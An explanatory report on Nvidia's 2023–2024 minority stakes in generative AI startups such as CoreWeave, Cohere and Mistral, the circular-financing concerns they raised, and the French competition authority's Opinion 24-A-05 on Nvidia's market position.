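# Nvidia's stakes in generative AI startups and the competition concerns they raised, 2023–2024

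## Which AI startups did Nvidia invest in, and on what terms?

Nvidia is an American chip designer and the main supplier of the processors companies use to train AI models. In 2023 and 2024 it bought small stakes in dozens of young companies, many of which also used its chips. They included Mistral AI, Inflection, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which train AI models; Hugging Face, a website where developers share models; and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips. Critics worried that Nvidia could influence which of its customers grew, because its chips were scarce and it owned shares in some of the companies buying them.

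### Chips, clouds and minority stakes

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. GPUs also suit AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, because this work divides easily into small pieces. A model developer, a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, may need thousands of GPUs running together for weeks or months. It then needs more to answer users' requests.

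Programmers control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's own software, which does not run on rivals' chips. A company that wants to move its CUDA code to another maker's chips has to adapt the code and test it again. The expense of that work may cancel out the savings from buying a cheaper chip.

Most startups rent their GPUs from cloud companies. The largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers and sell all kinds of computing. They are among Nvidia's biggest customers, but they are also designing their own chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, according to ComSoc Techblog's *FT* (2025), a summary of Financial Times reporting. CoreWeave is a specialised AI cloud company, or neocloud, that mainly rents out GPUs and depends on Nvidia for them.

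A minority stake is a shareholding too small to outvote the other shareholders combined, so it normally does not give its owner control of the company. The owner gains if the company's value rises and can usually vote. Some investors also negotiate a board seat, regular financial information or a veto over certain decisions. A 2% stake with a board seat can bring more influence than a 10% stake without one. Startups seldom publish these terms, so outsiders usually know little more than how much a funding round raised and who took part.

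### Nvidia's two investment teams

NVentures is Nvidia's venture capital fund, which Sid Siddeek ran in 2023. A separate corporate team under Vishal Bhagwati, the head of corporate development, made Nvidia's strategic investments. Late that year, Nvidia spokesperson Liz Archibald said in *How NVIDIA Fuels the AI Revolution With Investments in Game Changers* that NVentures aims for "strong financial returns" and more companies using Nvidia's products, while the corporate team looks for "strategic collaborations". Nvidia also runs Inception, a free programme that gives startups technical and marketing help and introduces them to outside investors.

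Most of the well-known stakes did not come from NVentures. Archibald listed CoreWeave, Inflection, Cohere and Hugging Face as corporate investments. NVentures had made 19 investments by then, mostly in less famous companies. Many of these worked in drug discovery and manufacturing, but a few made generative AI products, such as the video companies Synthesia and Twelve Labs. Neither list includes Mistral or AI21 Labs, and it is unconfirmed which team bought those stakes.

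The stakes that worried critics most came largely from Nvidia's corporate team, which the company says invests to strengthen its platform.

### The deals of 2023 and 2024

The table gives the first round in which Nvidia backed each of the six companies. Each amount is the total from all investors in that round.

| Company | Date | Whole round | Other investors | Nvidia team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
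| CoreWeave | April 2023 | $221 million | Magnetar Capital (lead) | Corporate |
| Cohere | June 2023 | $270 million | Inovia Capital (lead), Oracle, Salesforce, Index Ventures and others | Corporate |
| Inflection | June 2023 | $1.3 billion | Microsoft and others | Corporate |
| Hugging Face | August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce Ventures (lead), Google, Amazon, Intel and others | Corporate |
| AI21 Labs | August 2023, extended in November | $208 million | Google, Intel, Comcast and others | Unconfirmed |
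| Mistral AI | December 2023 | €385 million (about $415 million) | Andreessen Horowitz (lead), Salesforce and others | Unconfirmed |

The $1.3 billion for Inflection and the $270 million for Cohere include money from other investors. NBC San Diego's *Nvidia Invests in Google-Linked Generative A.I. Startup Cohere* names nine other investors in the Cohere round and gives no breakdown of the total. Struta (2024), writing for the data company S&P Global, found in Nvidia's accounts that the company spent $872 million on outside companies of every kind in the nine months to October 2023. That period includes the Inflection round, so Nvidia cannot have supplied the full $1.3 billion.

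The amount Nvidia itself put into a funding round rarely became public. In early 2025, the news site TechCrunch compiled a long list of Nvidia's larger investments, which EMEA Tribune's *Nvidia's AI empire* (2025) republished. The list gives Nvidia's own contribution for only one of them, OpenAI's October 2024 round, in which Nvidia reportedly invested $100 million of the $6.6 billion total, or about 1.5%.

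In June 2024, Nvidia invested again in two of the six companies, joining a $500 million round for Cohere and a $640 million round that valued Mistral at $6 billion. CoreWeave's valuation rose from about $2 billion to $19 billion, EMEA Tribune reported. Inflection, by contrast, lost its founders to Microsoft less than a year after the round. Nvidia has announced an agreement to buy all of Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so that stake may not remain a minority holding.

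Nvidia was seldom the only large technology company in these rounds. Microsoft backed Inflection, Google backed AI21 Labs, and both Google and Amazon backed Hugging Face. Technology giants made up almost half of Hugging Face's investors, according to S&P Global's *Untangling the web of strategic tech investment in generative AI* (2024). A startup with several such shareholders can turn to the others for money and cloud services if one becomes difficult, but it may still need Nvidia's chips.

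S&P Global observed in February 2024 that Nvidia had so far avoided OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist model developers, while backing OpenAI's rivals Cohere and Inflection. Large cloud companies had already invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's sole strategic investor, had committed $10 billion, and Amazon had committed $4 billion to Anthropic, which also had Google as a large backer. Nvidia first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, contributing $100 million.

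### How many deals?

Published counts of Nvidia's investments in 2023 range from 22 to 39. The figure of 35 became the best known after the Financial Times published it on 11 December 2023, citing estimates by the startup database Dealroom (PYMNTS, *Nvidia Invests in 35 AI Companies in 2023*, 2023). It was nearly six times the 2022 number, and The Decoder's *Nvidia leaps into AI investments, becoming the most active large-scale investor* (2023) reported that it made Nvidia the most active large investor in AI.

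Three weeks of the year still remained, however. A year later, the Financial Times again used Dealroom's data and counted 39 rounds for 2023 and 50 for 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *nvidia invested 1bn in ai companies in 2024*. BeBeez cites the same total, 89 startup rounds over the two years, ten of them in European companies.

PitchBook, another database, counted 34 deals in 2023 and 49 in 2024. According to EMEA Tribune, these counts exclude NVentures, which PitchBook credited with 24 further deals in 2024, up from 2 in 2022. Press accounts of Dealroom's figure mention no such exclusion, so the closeness of PitchBook's 2023 count to Dealroom's 35 is misleading. With NVentures included, PitchBook's 2024 total is 73, nearly 50% more than Dealroom's, so the databases must also differ in what they count as a deal. PitchBook's 2024 count later changed. Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding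 the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026) cites PitchBook data for 54 rounds in 2024 and nearly 67 in 2025.

S&P Global published two counts of Nvidia's investments for 2023, less than a month apart. Struta gave 38 rounds, including investments by Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures. *Untangling the web* gave 22, but it focuses on investments that technology companies made directly rather than through their venture arms, which may explain most of the difference.

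None of these numbers is official. Brownell (2023) reported that Nvidia had publicly announced only 14 of its investments by December 2023, and the databases had to piece together the rest. All of the databases show a steep rise from 2022.

The dollar amounts are more reliable because they come from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia invested $872 million in the nine months to October 2023, up from $83 million in the same period a year earlier. The $872 million covers both teams, according to W.Media's *Nvidia Dominates AI Investment Landscape*. Nvidia invested about $1 billion in the same period of 2024. Some reports present that as the total for 2024, but it also covers only nine months, according to ComSoc Techblog.

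### Why Nvidia invested

Nvidia said it invested to grow its "ecosystem", the companies and developers that build on its products. Archibald wrote that corporate investments "stimulate joint innovation, enhance the NVIDIA platform and expand the ecosystem". They also add to Nvidia's own research. In return, the startups get engineering help and marketing support as well as capital. Siddeek likewise emphasised backing companies that already used Nvidia's products, and S&P Global found that every company Nvidia had invested in used its chips or software.

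Nvidia chose companies that already had ties to it, so it could take a stake without pressuring them to buy its chips. But these companies were also likely to spend some of the money with Nvidia, which makes the investments hard to separate from its sales to them.

Nvidia also had a financial reason to invest, as it was earning cash faster than it could easily use it and large acquisitions had become difficult. Struta points to Arm, a British chip designer that Nvidia tried to buy until regulators effectively stopped the deal in 2022. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November 2023 that the company was looking for smaller acquisitions. Minority stakes avoid much of this problem because merger control, the review of acquisitions by competition authorities, usually applies only where control of a company changes hands.

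A fund manager quoted by ComSoc Techblog saw another motive. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google replace some of Nvidia's GPUs with their own chips, Nvidia will need other customers, and smaller AI companies could become a more important source of revenue. "Right now Nvidia wants there to be more competition", the manager said. On that view, the stakes helped new companies compete with the large cloud providers. This fits the pattern of deals in 2023 quite well, but it is one investor's interpretation, not a policy that Nvidia announced, and the manager's fund held shares in several of the same startups.

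### The portfolio since 2024

The deals that first alarmed critics were small compared with those that followed. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* that Nvidia's equity holdings grew from about $2.2 billion in July 2024 to $7 billion in July 2025 and $99 billion in July 2026. Its holdings in private companies alone grew from $1.3 billion in January 2024 to $3.4 billion in January 2025 and $22.3 billion in January 2026, according to the annual report figures in edgar.tools' *Non-marketable Equity Securities* (2026).

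OpenAI accounts for much of the change. In February 2026 Nvidia committed $30 billion to it as part of a $110 billion round. That is more than thirteen times the value of Nvidia's entire portfolio in July 2024, and 300 times its reported first investment in OpenAI. Dina reported that Kress told analysts Nvidia had put a total of nearly $50 billion into leading AI labs. Anthropic is now among them, along with Mistral, Cohere and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia also invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and $2 billion in Nebius, another neocloud, in March.

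The $99 billion includes more than startup stakes. Nvidia (2026) divided it in its quarterly filing into $47.7 billion of shares in public companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure. The public shares included a stake in the chipmaker Intel that cost $5 billion and was worth $30 billion at the end of June. Rising prices also added much of the value elsewhere. Between January and July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded gains of $23.7 billion.

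Nvidia has since reported holdings of $109.7 billion as of 25 October 2026, of which $65.5 billion was mainly in private companies, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). The total grew by about 17% in three months, from a comparable $93.9 billion in July. The higher July figure of $99 billion is not comparable because it also counts about $5 billion of shares that Nvidia cannot yet sell and records elsewhere on its balance sheet.

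The terms have become more varied as the sums have grown. By July Nvidia had promised a further $25 billion of equity investments, subject to conditions. It also guarantees some customers' obligations and must pay if they default. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that its credit guarantees reached $118 billion by October. Of that, $105 billion supports a single data centre project in Ohio. Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds came to another $32 billion. These arrangements have made circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers that buy its products, a more pressing question than it was in 2023.

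Whether Nvidia will keep investing at this pace is uncertain. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who built the strategy, has left the post, and Kress is running the company in the interim. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that startups and neoclouds are preparing for a slowdown. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that he expects Kress to continue the strategy with "a little more conservatism".

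## Could Nvidia's chip supply and shareholdings decide which AI developers grow?

Critics argued that Nvidia had the means and a motive to help the AI companies in which it owned shares outgrow the others. They reasoned that GPUs were scarce in 2023, that training a large model took thousands of them, and that Nvidia influenced who received the newest ones first. The argument that Nvidia had the means is fairly sound. The shares themselves were a weak reason for favouritism, but Nvidia had stronger ones.

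### The shortage of 2023

Demand for AI computing jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and chip production could not keep up. GPU users had trouble getting supplies, according to *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024), a study of generative AI by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. Nvidia could not increase production on its own because it designs its GPUs but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them.

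Buyers had few substitutes for Nvidia's chips. One company told the Autorité that training would take 1,000 times longer without GPUs. Another said that AI developers made only "very marginal" use of ROCm, AMD's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software.

When orders exceed supply and prices do not rise enough to balance them, the seller has to choose which orders to fill first. A delay of a few months matters to a model developer whose competitors are already training on the new chips. The Autorité de la concurrence found that large technology companies could buy in bulk and negotiate preferential agreements with suppliers such as Nvidia. The clearest evidence of special treatment therefore concerns Nvidia's biggest customers rather than the startups it had invested in.

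*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could use AI chips to influence who develops advanced AI, because chips are physical goods that a supplier can count and withhold, and very few companies make them. The paper is about public policy, but a dominant chip supplier could use the same control for commercial reasons.

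### What thousands of GPUs cost

In 2024 Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for AI training. One company told the Autorité that an H100 cost between €30,000 and €40,000. It said one GPU may be enough to run a finished model, but training a large model takes several thousand, and training the largest takes tens of thousands.

At those prices, 10,000 H100s cost €300 million to €400 million, excluding buildings, power and staff. The table shows how many H100s each model developer could have bought with its entire 2023 funding round. The euro amounts for Cohere and AI21 Labs are approximate conversions.

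| Developer | Whole round | H100s at €40,000 | H100s at €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | €1.2 billion | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Mistral AI | €385 million | 9,600 | 12,800 |
| Cohere | €250 million | 6,200 | 8,300 |
| AI21 Labs | €195 million | 4,900 | 6,500 |

Only Inflection could have bought 10,000 GPUs and kept most of its money. Mistral would have spent at least three-quarters of its funding round on them.

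Most developers rented computing power rather than buying their own chips. The Autorité concluded that the cloud appeared to be the only way to get enough computing power for training, except for the technology giants and a few companies with large data centres of their own. Renting spreads the cost over time, but developers still depend on Nvidia. A startup's access depends on which cloud providers receive the new chips and which customers those providers choose to serve.

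### How much a small stake is worth to Nvidia

An example with invented numbers shows how little Nvidia gains through its shares. Suppose two startups each offer €30,000 for the same GPU, and Nvidia owns 5% of one of them. If that startup earns €10,000 in profit from the chip, Nvidia's share is €500, or 1.7% of the price. If the other startup raised its offer to €31,000, Nvidia would earn more by selling to it.

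In a shortage, though, Nvidia sells every chip anyway, so favouring the startup it part-owns costs almost nothing, and the €500 its stake brings in per chip might be enough to decide which startup gets the chips. But if the startup that missed out later moves to a rival's chips, each lost sale costs Nvidia €30,000 in revenue, as much as its stake brings in from 60 favoured chips.

The example leaves out the possibility that early chips might help a startup release a leading model, after which its value could rise by much more than the profit from the chips. For a 5% stake to gain €30,000 per chip, the startup's value would have to rise by €600,000 per chip. Across 10,000 chips that is €6 billion, roughly investors' valuation of Mistral in June 2024.

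Nvidia had better reasons to help young companies, which would apply even if it owned no shares in them. One was to have more customers besides the hyperscalers, which were designing their own chips. Google already had its tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon its Trainium chips, and Microsoft announced its Maia chips in 2023. The Autorité also noted that large technology companies were starting to develop alternatives to CUDA.

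Nvidia also invests in startups to keep developers on CUDA. A startup that writes its software for Nvidia's GPUs will probably keep buying them as it grows. Avram Miller, who co-founded Intel's venture capital arm, made this point in The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Ramps Up Its Venture Capital Ambitions*. He expected the startups' growth to be worth far more to Nvidia than the returns on its shares in them.

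If Miller is right, selling the stakes would not end Nvidia's incentive to favour some buyers. Outsiders could still use the stakes as a sign of which companies Nvidia wants to succeed.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose details of its business when it went public in March 2025. It started as a cryptocurrency company in 2017 and launched its cloud service in 2020, and its revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 it ran more than 250,000 GPUs, all from Nvidia, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*. Its customers' contracts required Nvidia GPUs, so it could not easily switch to another supplier.

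CoreWeave also got new chips early. It was among the first to run large clusters of H100s and their successor, the H200. It was the first cloud company to make systems with the newer GB200 generally available. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists speed to market with the latest GPUs among its advantages over the hyperscalers.

Early access fits the critics' argument but does not prove favouritism. CoreWeave says it can put new chips into service within two weeks of receiving them from server makers such as Dell, so some of its lead may come from good engineering. It placed individual orders and had no long-term contract that guaranteed its supply. It therefore had no contractual right to priority, but Nvidia could have slowed its growth without breaking any agreement.

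Nvidia has less direct control over deliveries than these facts suggest. Only 17% of CoreWeave's purchases in 2025 came directly from Nvidia, according to CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* of April 2026. Many of the GPUs evidently arrived inside servers that other companies built.

Nvidia is also a CoreWeave customer. It paid about $320 million for cloud services between April 2023 and the end of 2024, roughly 15% of CoreWeave's revenue in those two years. It paid another $326 million in 2025, nearer 6% of that year's revenue. Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave's other customers leave unused. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports Nvidia's explanation that the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be available when needed.

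CoreWeave paid for most of its growth with debt. It would sign a customer, then borrow through a subsidiary to buy the GPU servers for that contract, with the subsidiary's assets as security. The investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led a $2.3 billion loan of this kind in July 2023 and a $7.6 billion one in May 2024. The size of each advance under the second loan depended on the servers' depreciated price and the customer's credit rating.

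This way of borrowing makes early access to new GPUs more valuable. A cloud company uses them to attract customers, then borrows against those customers' contracts to buy more GPUs. A company that receives its chips six months late starts this cycle later, when its rivals may already have signed the best customers.

Nvidia's shares give it little formal power over CoreWeave. It held 47.2 million shares after its January 2026 investment. In April, that was about 8.7% of CoreWeave's shares but only about 3.3% of the votes, because one class of shares, held mainly by the founders, carries ten votes per share. Any influence Nvidia has over CoreWeave comes mainly from being its supplier.

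CoreWeave also sold computing to companies that Nvidia had not backed. Its customers included Cohere and Mistral, which Nvidia had backed, but 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft, one of the hyperscalers that Nvidia supposedly wanted to rely on less. CoreWeave has since found more customers, and by the end of 2025 none accounted for more than 35% of its contracted future revenue.

### Circular financing

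Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave are an example of circular financing. This became a much larger issue in September 2025, when Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. Smith (2025) observes in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every warning of an AI bust mentions deals like this one.

Critics mainly worry that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. If a customer can buy chips only because Nvidia supplied the money, the sale is weak evidence that AI services can earn enough to pay for them. A downturn could also cost Nvidia sales, reduce the value of its shares in customers and force it to honour its guarantees. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's financing of its customers to a Jenga tower and considers what would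 happen if it collapsed.

Nvidia has also been accused of using financing deals to keep GPU prices high. TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims* draws on a Wall Street Journal profile of Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive. Financing could have this effect by replacing discounts. A supplier that cuts its price for one customer may have to cut it for others. If it instead invests in that customer on generous terms, it can help the customer without lowering its list price. An investment at a fair market price would not work as a discount.

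Nvidia rejects the comparison with earlier suppliers that financed customers to support their own sales. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it said that it did not rely on such financing to increase revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere.

CoreWeave's accounts support the second claim. The company planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Nvidia's $2 billion investment in January 2026 would cover about 5% of that spending.

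But CoreWeave's reliance on borrowing is risky. Its net interest costs reached $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 23% of its revenue. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". Nvidia's promise to buy unused capacity may have made lenders more willing to finance CoreWeave, so Nvidia's cash investments alone may understate how much it helped the company.

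Who gets this support matters for competition between AI companies, because a cloud company with Nvidia's money and guarantees can expand faster than one without them. A smaller chipmaker may also struggle to win customers if it has to offer billions of dollars in financing along with its chips. Both problems could arise even if every financed customer repaid its debts.

### What Nvidia says about priority

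Siddeek, the head of NVentures, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the main test for an investment was relevance to Nvidia's technology, according to Slashdot. His statement explains how Nvidia chose startups, but not whether they received chips sooner.

Nvidia offers these startups engineering and marketing help. Advice from its engineers could help them use new chips sooner, but this is not the same as priority access to GPUs. After the OpenAI announcement in September 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said that every customer would remain a top priority, whether or not Nvidia held an equity stake in it.

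Outsiders cannot check this promise because Nvidia does not publish its order book. A proper test would compare similar companies that ordered the same chips at the same time, some with Nvidia as a shareholder and some without. If the companies Nvidia had invested in regularly paid less or received their chips earlier, the critics would have strong evidence.

### The developers that grew without Nvidia's money

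OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest specialist model developers of this period, both outgrew the developers that Nvidia had backed, although Nvidia owned no part of either for most of that time. This weakens the critics' case because it shows that a developer could succeed without Nvidia as a shareholder.

Money and computing power were not enough for a developer to grow either, because it also had to keep the staff who could use them. Inflection, which was building a personal AI assistant, raised $1.3 billion and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s with Nvidia and CoreWeave. At the prices given to the Autorité, the cluster would have cost €660 million to €880 million. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its 70 staff, and the co-founders went on to run Microsoft's new AI division.

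Microsoft provided OpenAI's computing, and Amazon and Google gave Anthropic access to their own chips. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a developer backed by a large cloud company can do without Nvidia as a shareholder, but it does not settle whether Nvidia could decide which other developers grow. Critics worry about startups that have no such partner and are therefore in a weaker position.

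Inflection's failure is also only one case. Priority access might considerably improve a startup's chances without saving every company that gets it. Some of the companies that a chip shortage harms most are hard to find afterwards because they never train a competitive model or attract much attention, so a list of well-known developers leaves them out.

### Scarcity and rival chips by late 2026

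Demand for Nvidia's chips was still growing quickly in late 2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Nvidia was therefore supplying far more chips than in 2023, but its customers also wanted more.

Electricity and data centres have become more serious limits on growth. In its 2025 listing documents, CoreWeave put its small number of suppliers ahead of power in its summary of risks, but a year later it put power first. Nvidia's decisions about deliveries are now somewhat less important than they were during the 2023 shortage, because a company that receives its GPUs on time may lack the power or data centre space to run them.

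The largest developers also have more alternatives to Nvidia. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy large numbers of AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic said it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. Either company can now threaten to take more of its business elsewhere if Nvidia treats it badly.

Smaller developers have less freedom to choose their chips. CoreWeave still used only Nvidia's GPUs in April 2026, so a startup that rents from it gets Nvidia's chips. The startup can rent TPUs from Google instead, but it then has to adapt its software and depend on a company that sells competing AI models.

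## What did the French competition authority say in Opinion 24-A-05?

In June 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence wrote that Nvidia appeared to have a dominant position in the chips used to train AI models. It also reported other companies' concerns about Nvidia and explained how minority stakes can harm competition. Because the opinion was advisory, the authority did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing or make a legal finding.

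### An advisory opinion

The Autorité opened its inquiry into generative AI on its own initiative in February 2024. It ran a public consultation until 22 March, held a hearing on 29 May and adopted the opinion on 28 June. More than 40 companies and other interested parties replied to the consultation, along with about a dozen associations, according to France's contribution to the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The Autorité also heard representatives of Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange, the startup association France Digitale and a French government department. Nvidia is not among those listed as heard, though it may have replied to the consultation.

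In paragraph 5, the Autorité said it wanted to improve understanding of the sector, outline possible risks and make recommendations. It was not judging anyone's conduct under the EU or French rules on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance. To penalise a company under those rules, it would have to bring a separate case, starting with a statement of objections, which sets out the charges.

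heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* reported that the authority had "found evidence of illegal activities", but the statement it quoted in support mentions only "potential risks". The opinion attributes that list of risks to France Digitale.

### The Autorité's view of Nvidia and other companies' fears

In paragraph 241, the Autorité wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train large AI models. A dominant position is market power that lets a company act largely independently of its competitors and customers. It is legal to have one but illegal to abuse it. The statement about Nvidia is the Autorité's own assessment, drawn from the evidence on GPU shortages and CUDA.

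In paragraph 233, the French competition authority called it premature to draw definitive conclusions about the boundaries of the relevant markets or how much power certain companies have in them. Its reasons applied more to AI models than to chips, because models vary widely and developers were still working out how to sell them. But an authority that wanted to prove Nvidia's dominance would still have to define a market for chips and decide, for example, whether it includes Google's TPUs, which Google mostly rents out through its own cloud.

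The fears in paragraph 242 came from other companies:

- France Digitale pointed to possible price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers.
- Others worried about the sector's dependence on CUDA, the only software fully compatible with Nvidia's GPUs.
- General-purpose cloud companies were concerned about Nvidia's investments in specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which compete with them.

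In paragraph 243, the Autorité described a different danger, that the largest technology companies could end up controlling computing power. These companies had preferential access to Nvidia's GPUs, were designing their own chips and were investing in startups. Nvidia is mainly their supplier here, and its support for smaller cloud providers might even reduce the danger. The Autorité added at the end of the passage that its investigators were watching the graphics card sector, where they had carried out a raid in September 2023.

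France's later contribution to the OECD lists the same possible abuses, from price fixing to discrimination, but does not attribute them to France Digitale, so they read as the authority's own concerns. It also describes Nvidia's position as "prominent" instead of "dominant", though both English texts are translations from French, so the change may mean little.

### France Digitale's 80% figure

France Digitale interviewed about 40 companies for its study, *From chips to apps, can Europe compete in generative AI?*, published in April 2024. Maya Noël, France Digitale's director, told an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that the association represents more than 2,000 companies as well as venture capital funds. Its members include cloud companies, some of which may compete with CoreWeave. The association therefore knows the market well but also has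 an interest in it.

In the passage of the study that the Autorité quoted, France Digitale wrote that specialised clouds have a "Preferred Partnership" with Nvidia that lets them offer GPU access at "80% more cost-effective rates" than general-purpose clouds. France Digitale feared unfair price competition, above all for medium-sized cloud companies without the hyperscalers' money. The Autorité repeated the figure but did not confirm it.

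France Digitale's 80% figure could mean that a specialised cloud is 80% cheaper than a general-purpose one, or that it provides 80% more computing per euro. If a general-purpose cloud charges €4 an hour for a GPU, the specialised cloud would charge €0.80 under the first meaning and about €2.22, or 44% less, under the second. The quoted passage does not make clear which meaning France Digitale intended. It also omits the chip, the length of the rental and the clouds compared, so readers cannot check the figure from the passage alone.

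The number probably comes from CoreWeave's advertising. In 2023 press releases, CoreWeave said its service was up to 80% less expensive than the large public clouds. That is a best-case figure from the company selling the service.

France Digitale's explanation for the low prices is also doubtful. "Preferred" is a level in Nvidia's partner programme. CoreWeave advertised "the industry's best economics" when it announced that it had joined at that level, and says it later became the programme's first "Elite" cloud provider for computing. Partner status is separate from share ownership, so even a discount for partners would not show that Nvidia's stake had lowered CoreWeave's prices. A specialised cloud may also be cheaper because it runs fewer services or accepts a smaller profit margin.

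Low prices help the startups that rent GPUs. They become a competition problem if Nvidia gives one cloud company better terms than similar buyers and this drives out rivals that could have matched that company's prices on equal terms. To test this, an authority would have to compare the invoices that several cloud companies received from Nvidia and from server makers.

### How a minority stake can help or harm competition

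The Autorité called large companies' investments in AI startups "essential to the development of the AI sector" and did not treat minority stakes as a problem in themselves. Training AI models is so expensive that only a few large companies can afford to back the startups doing it. Their investments give startups money and technology, and give the investors access to new products. Nvidia's investments fit this description, since Mistral and Cohere needed large sums to compete with developers backed by the hyperscalers.

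The authority saw several ways a stake in an AI startup could reduce competition. It listed Nvidia's investments in Mistral AI, Inflection, Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the AI software company Deci, but most of the examples it used to explain the possible harm involved Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

A company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to compete hard against it. With a 10% share of the competitor's profits, it gets back €10 of every €100 in profit it loses to that competitor. It might also stop developing its own product and use the competitor's instead. This concern applies more to Microsoft than to Nvidia, because Microsoft developed AI models while backing OpenAI and Mistral. Nvidia also has its own models, including the Nemotron-4 family it released in June 2024, but it earns far more from selling chips to other developers, so it has little reason to want fewer models.

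The Autorité described a company that invests in one of its suppliers and then favours it when buying, which puts the supplier's competitors at a disadvantage. Nvidia usually invests in its customers instead, though one of them, CoreWeave, also rents computing to Nvidia. The Autorité's other example was a cloud company that strengthens its position through an exclusive agreement with a model developer, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

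Critics of Nvidia mainly feared foreclosure, meaning that it might withhold chips from some developers while supplying those it part-owned. The Autorité warned that developers could lose access to chips, but in a separate passage about companies active at several levels of the industry. It did not explain how a small shareholding would give Nvidia a reason to withhold chips. One company that replied to the consultation came closer, warning that startups could become dependent on an investor's chips or infrastructure.

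An investor may see a startup's sensitive information, such as business plans, current prices or technical details, and adjust its own behaviour before the startup acts. One reply to the consultation described a cloud company learning through a model developer what its competitors were asking the model and which products they planned. With similar access, Nvidia could learn that a developer was about to switch to AMD or Google chips and offer it a discount before it switched. Nvidia could also learn about many other companies' computing needs through CoreWeave. But a small shareholder does not automatically see such plans, and Nvidia already learns a good deal from its customers' orders.

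A shareholder with stakes in several competitors can pass information between them, face conflicts of interest or influence their decisions. The Autorité's examples were Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Mistral, and the investments by both Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Nvidia, which had backed four competing model developers, would have been at least as good an example. But it had little to gain from reducing competition between them, because developers buy more chips when they compete to train better models. A more plausible risk is that Nvidia would favour one of them, which would depend on its power as a supplier.

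### Which legal rules could apply to the stakes?

Merger control applies to a minority stake only if it brings a lasting change of control. The test is "decisive influence" over the company's strategy, which an investor can have without a majority of the shares. A veto over important decisions, a shareholder agreement or the right to appoint certain executives may be enough. In 1991 the Autorité's predecessor found that the razor maker Gillette had decisive influence over its rival Wilkinson without holding any votes. Gillette held bonds convertible into shares in Wilkinson's owner, and agreements let it influence Wilkinson's commercial policy.

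The Autorité also considers a company's business ties, because an investor may have more influence if it is the only industry shareholder alongside purely financial investors, or if it has an exclusive commercial contract with the company. Among Nvidia's investments, CoreWeave comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it depends on Nvidia's GPUs and a financial firm led its April 2023 funding round. But Nvidia has only a small share of CoreWeave's votes. Cohere, AI21 Labs and Hugging Face each had at least one other large technology company as a shareholder.

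Even if an investor gains control, it has to notify the deal in advance only if the companies' revenues exceed certain thresholds. Young AI companies can be worth billions and still have very little revenue. An investor that fails to make a required notification can face a French fine of up to 5% of its revenue.

#### Article 22 and the Illumina/Grail judgment

The Autorité hoped that important deals below the thresholds would be caught by Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities ask the European Commission to review a merger. From 2021 the Commission encouraged them to do so even when they had no power to review the deal themselves. It used this approach when Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test company Grail, which had no revenue in the EU.

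When the Autorité adopted its opinion, one of the EU court's advisers had already rejected the Commission's practice of accepting merger referrals from countries whose own law gives them no power to review the merger. The Autorité wrote that the issue would need reconsidering if the judges agreed with him. They did so on 3 September 2024, ruling that the Commission cannot accept such referrals, and the Commission withdrew its guidance later that year.

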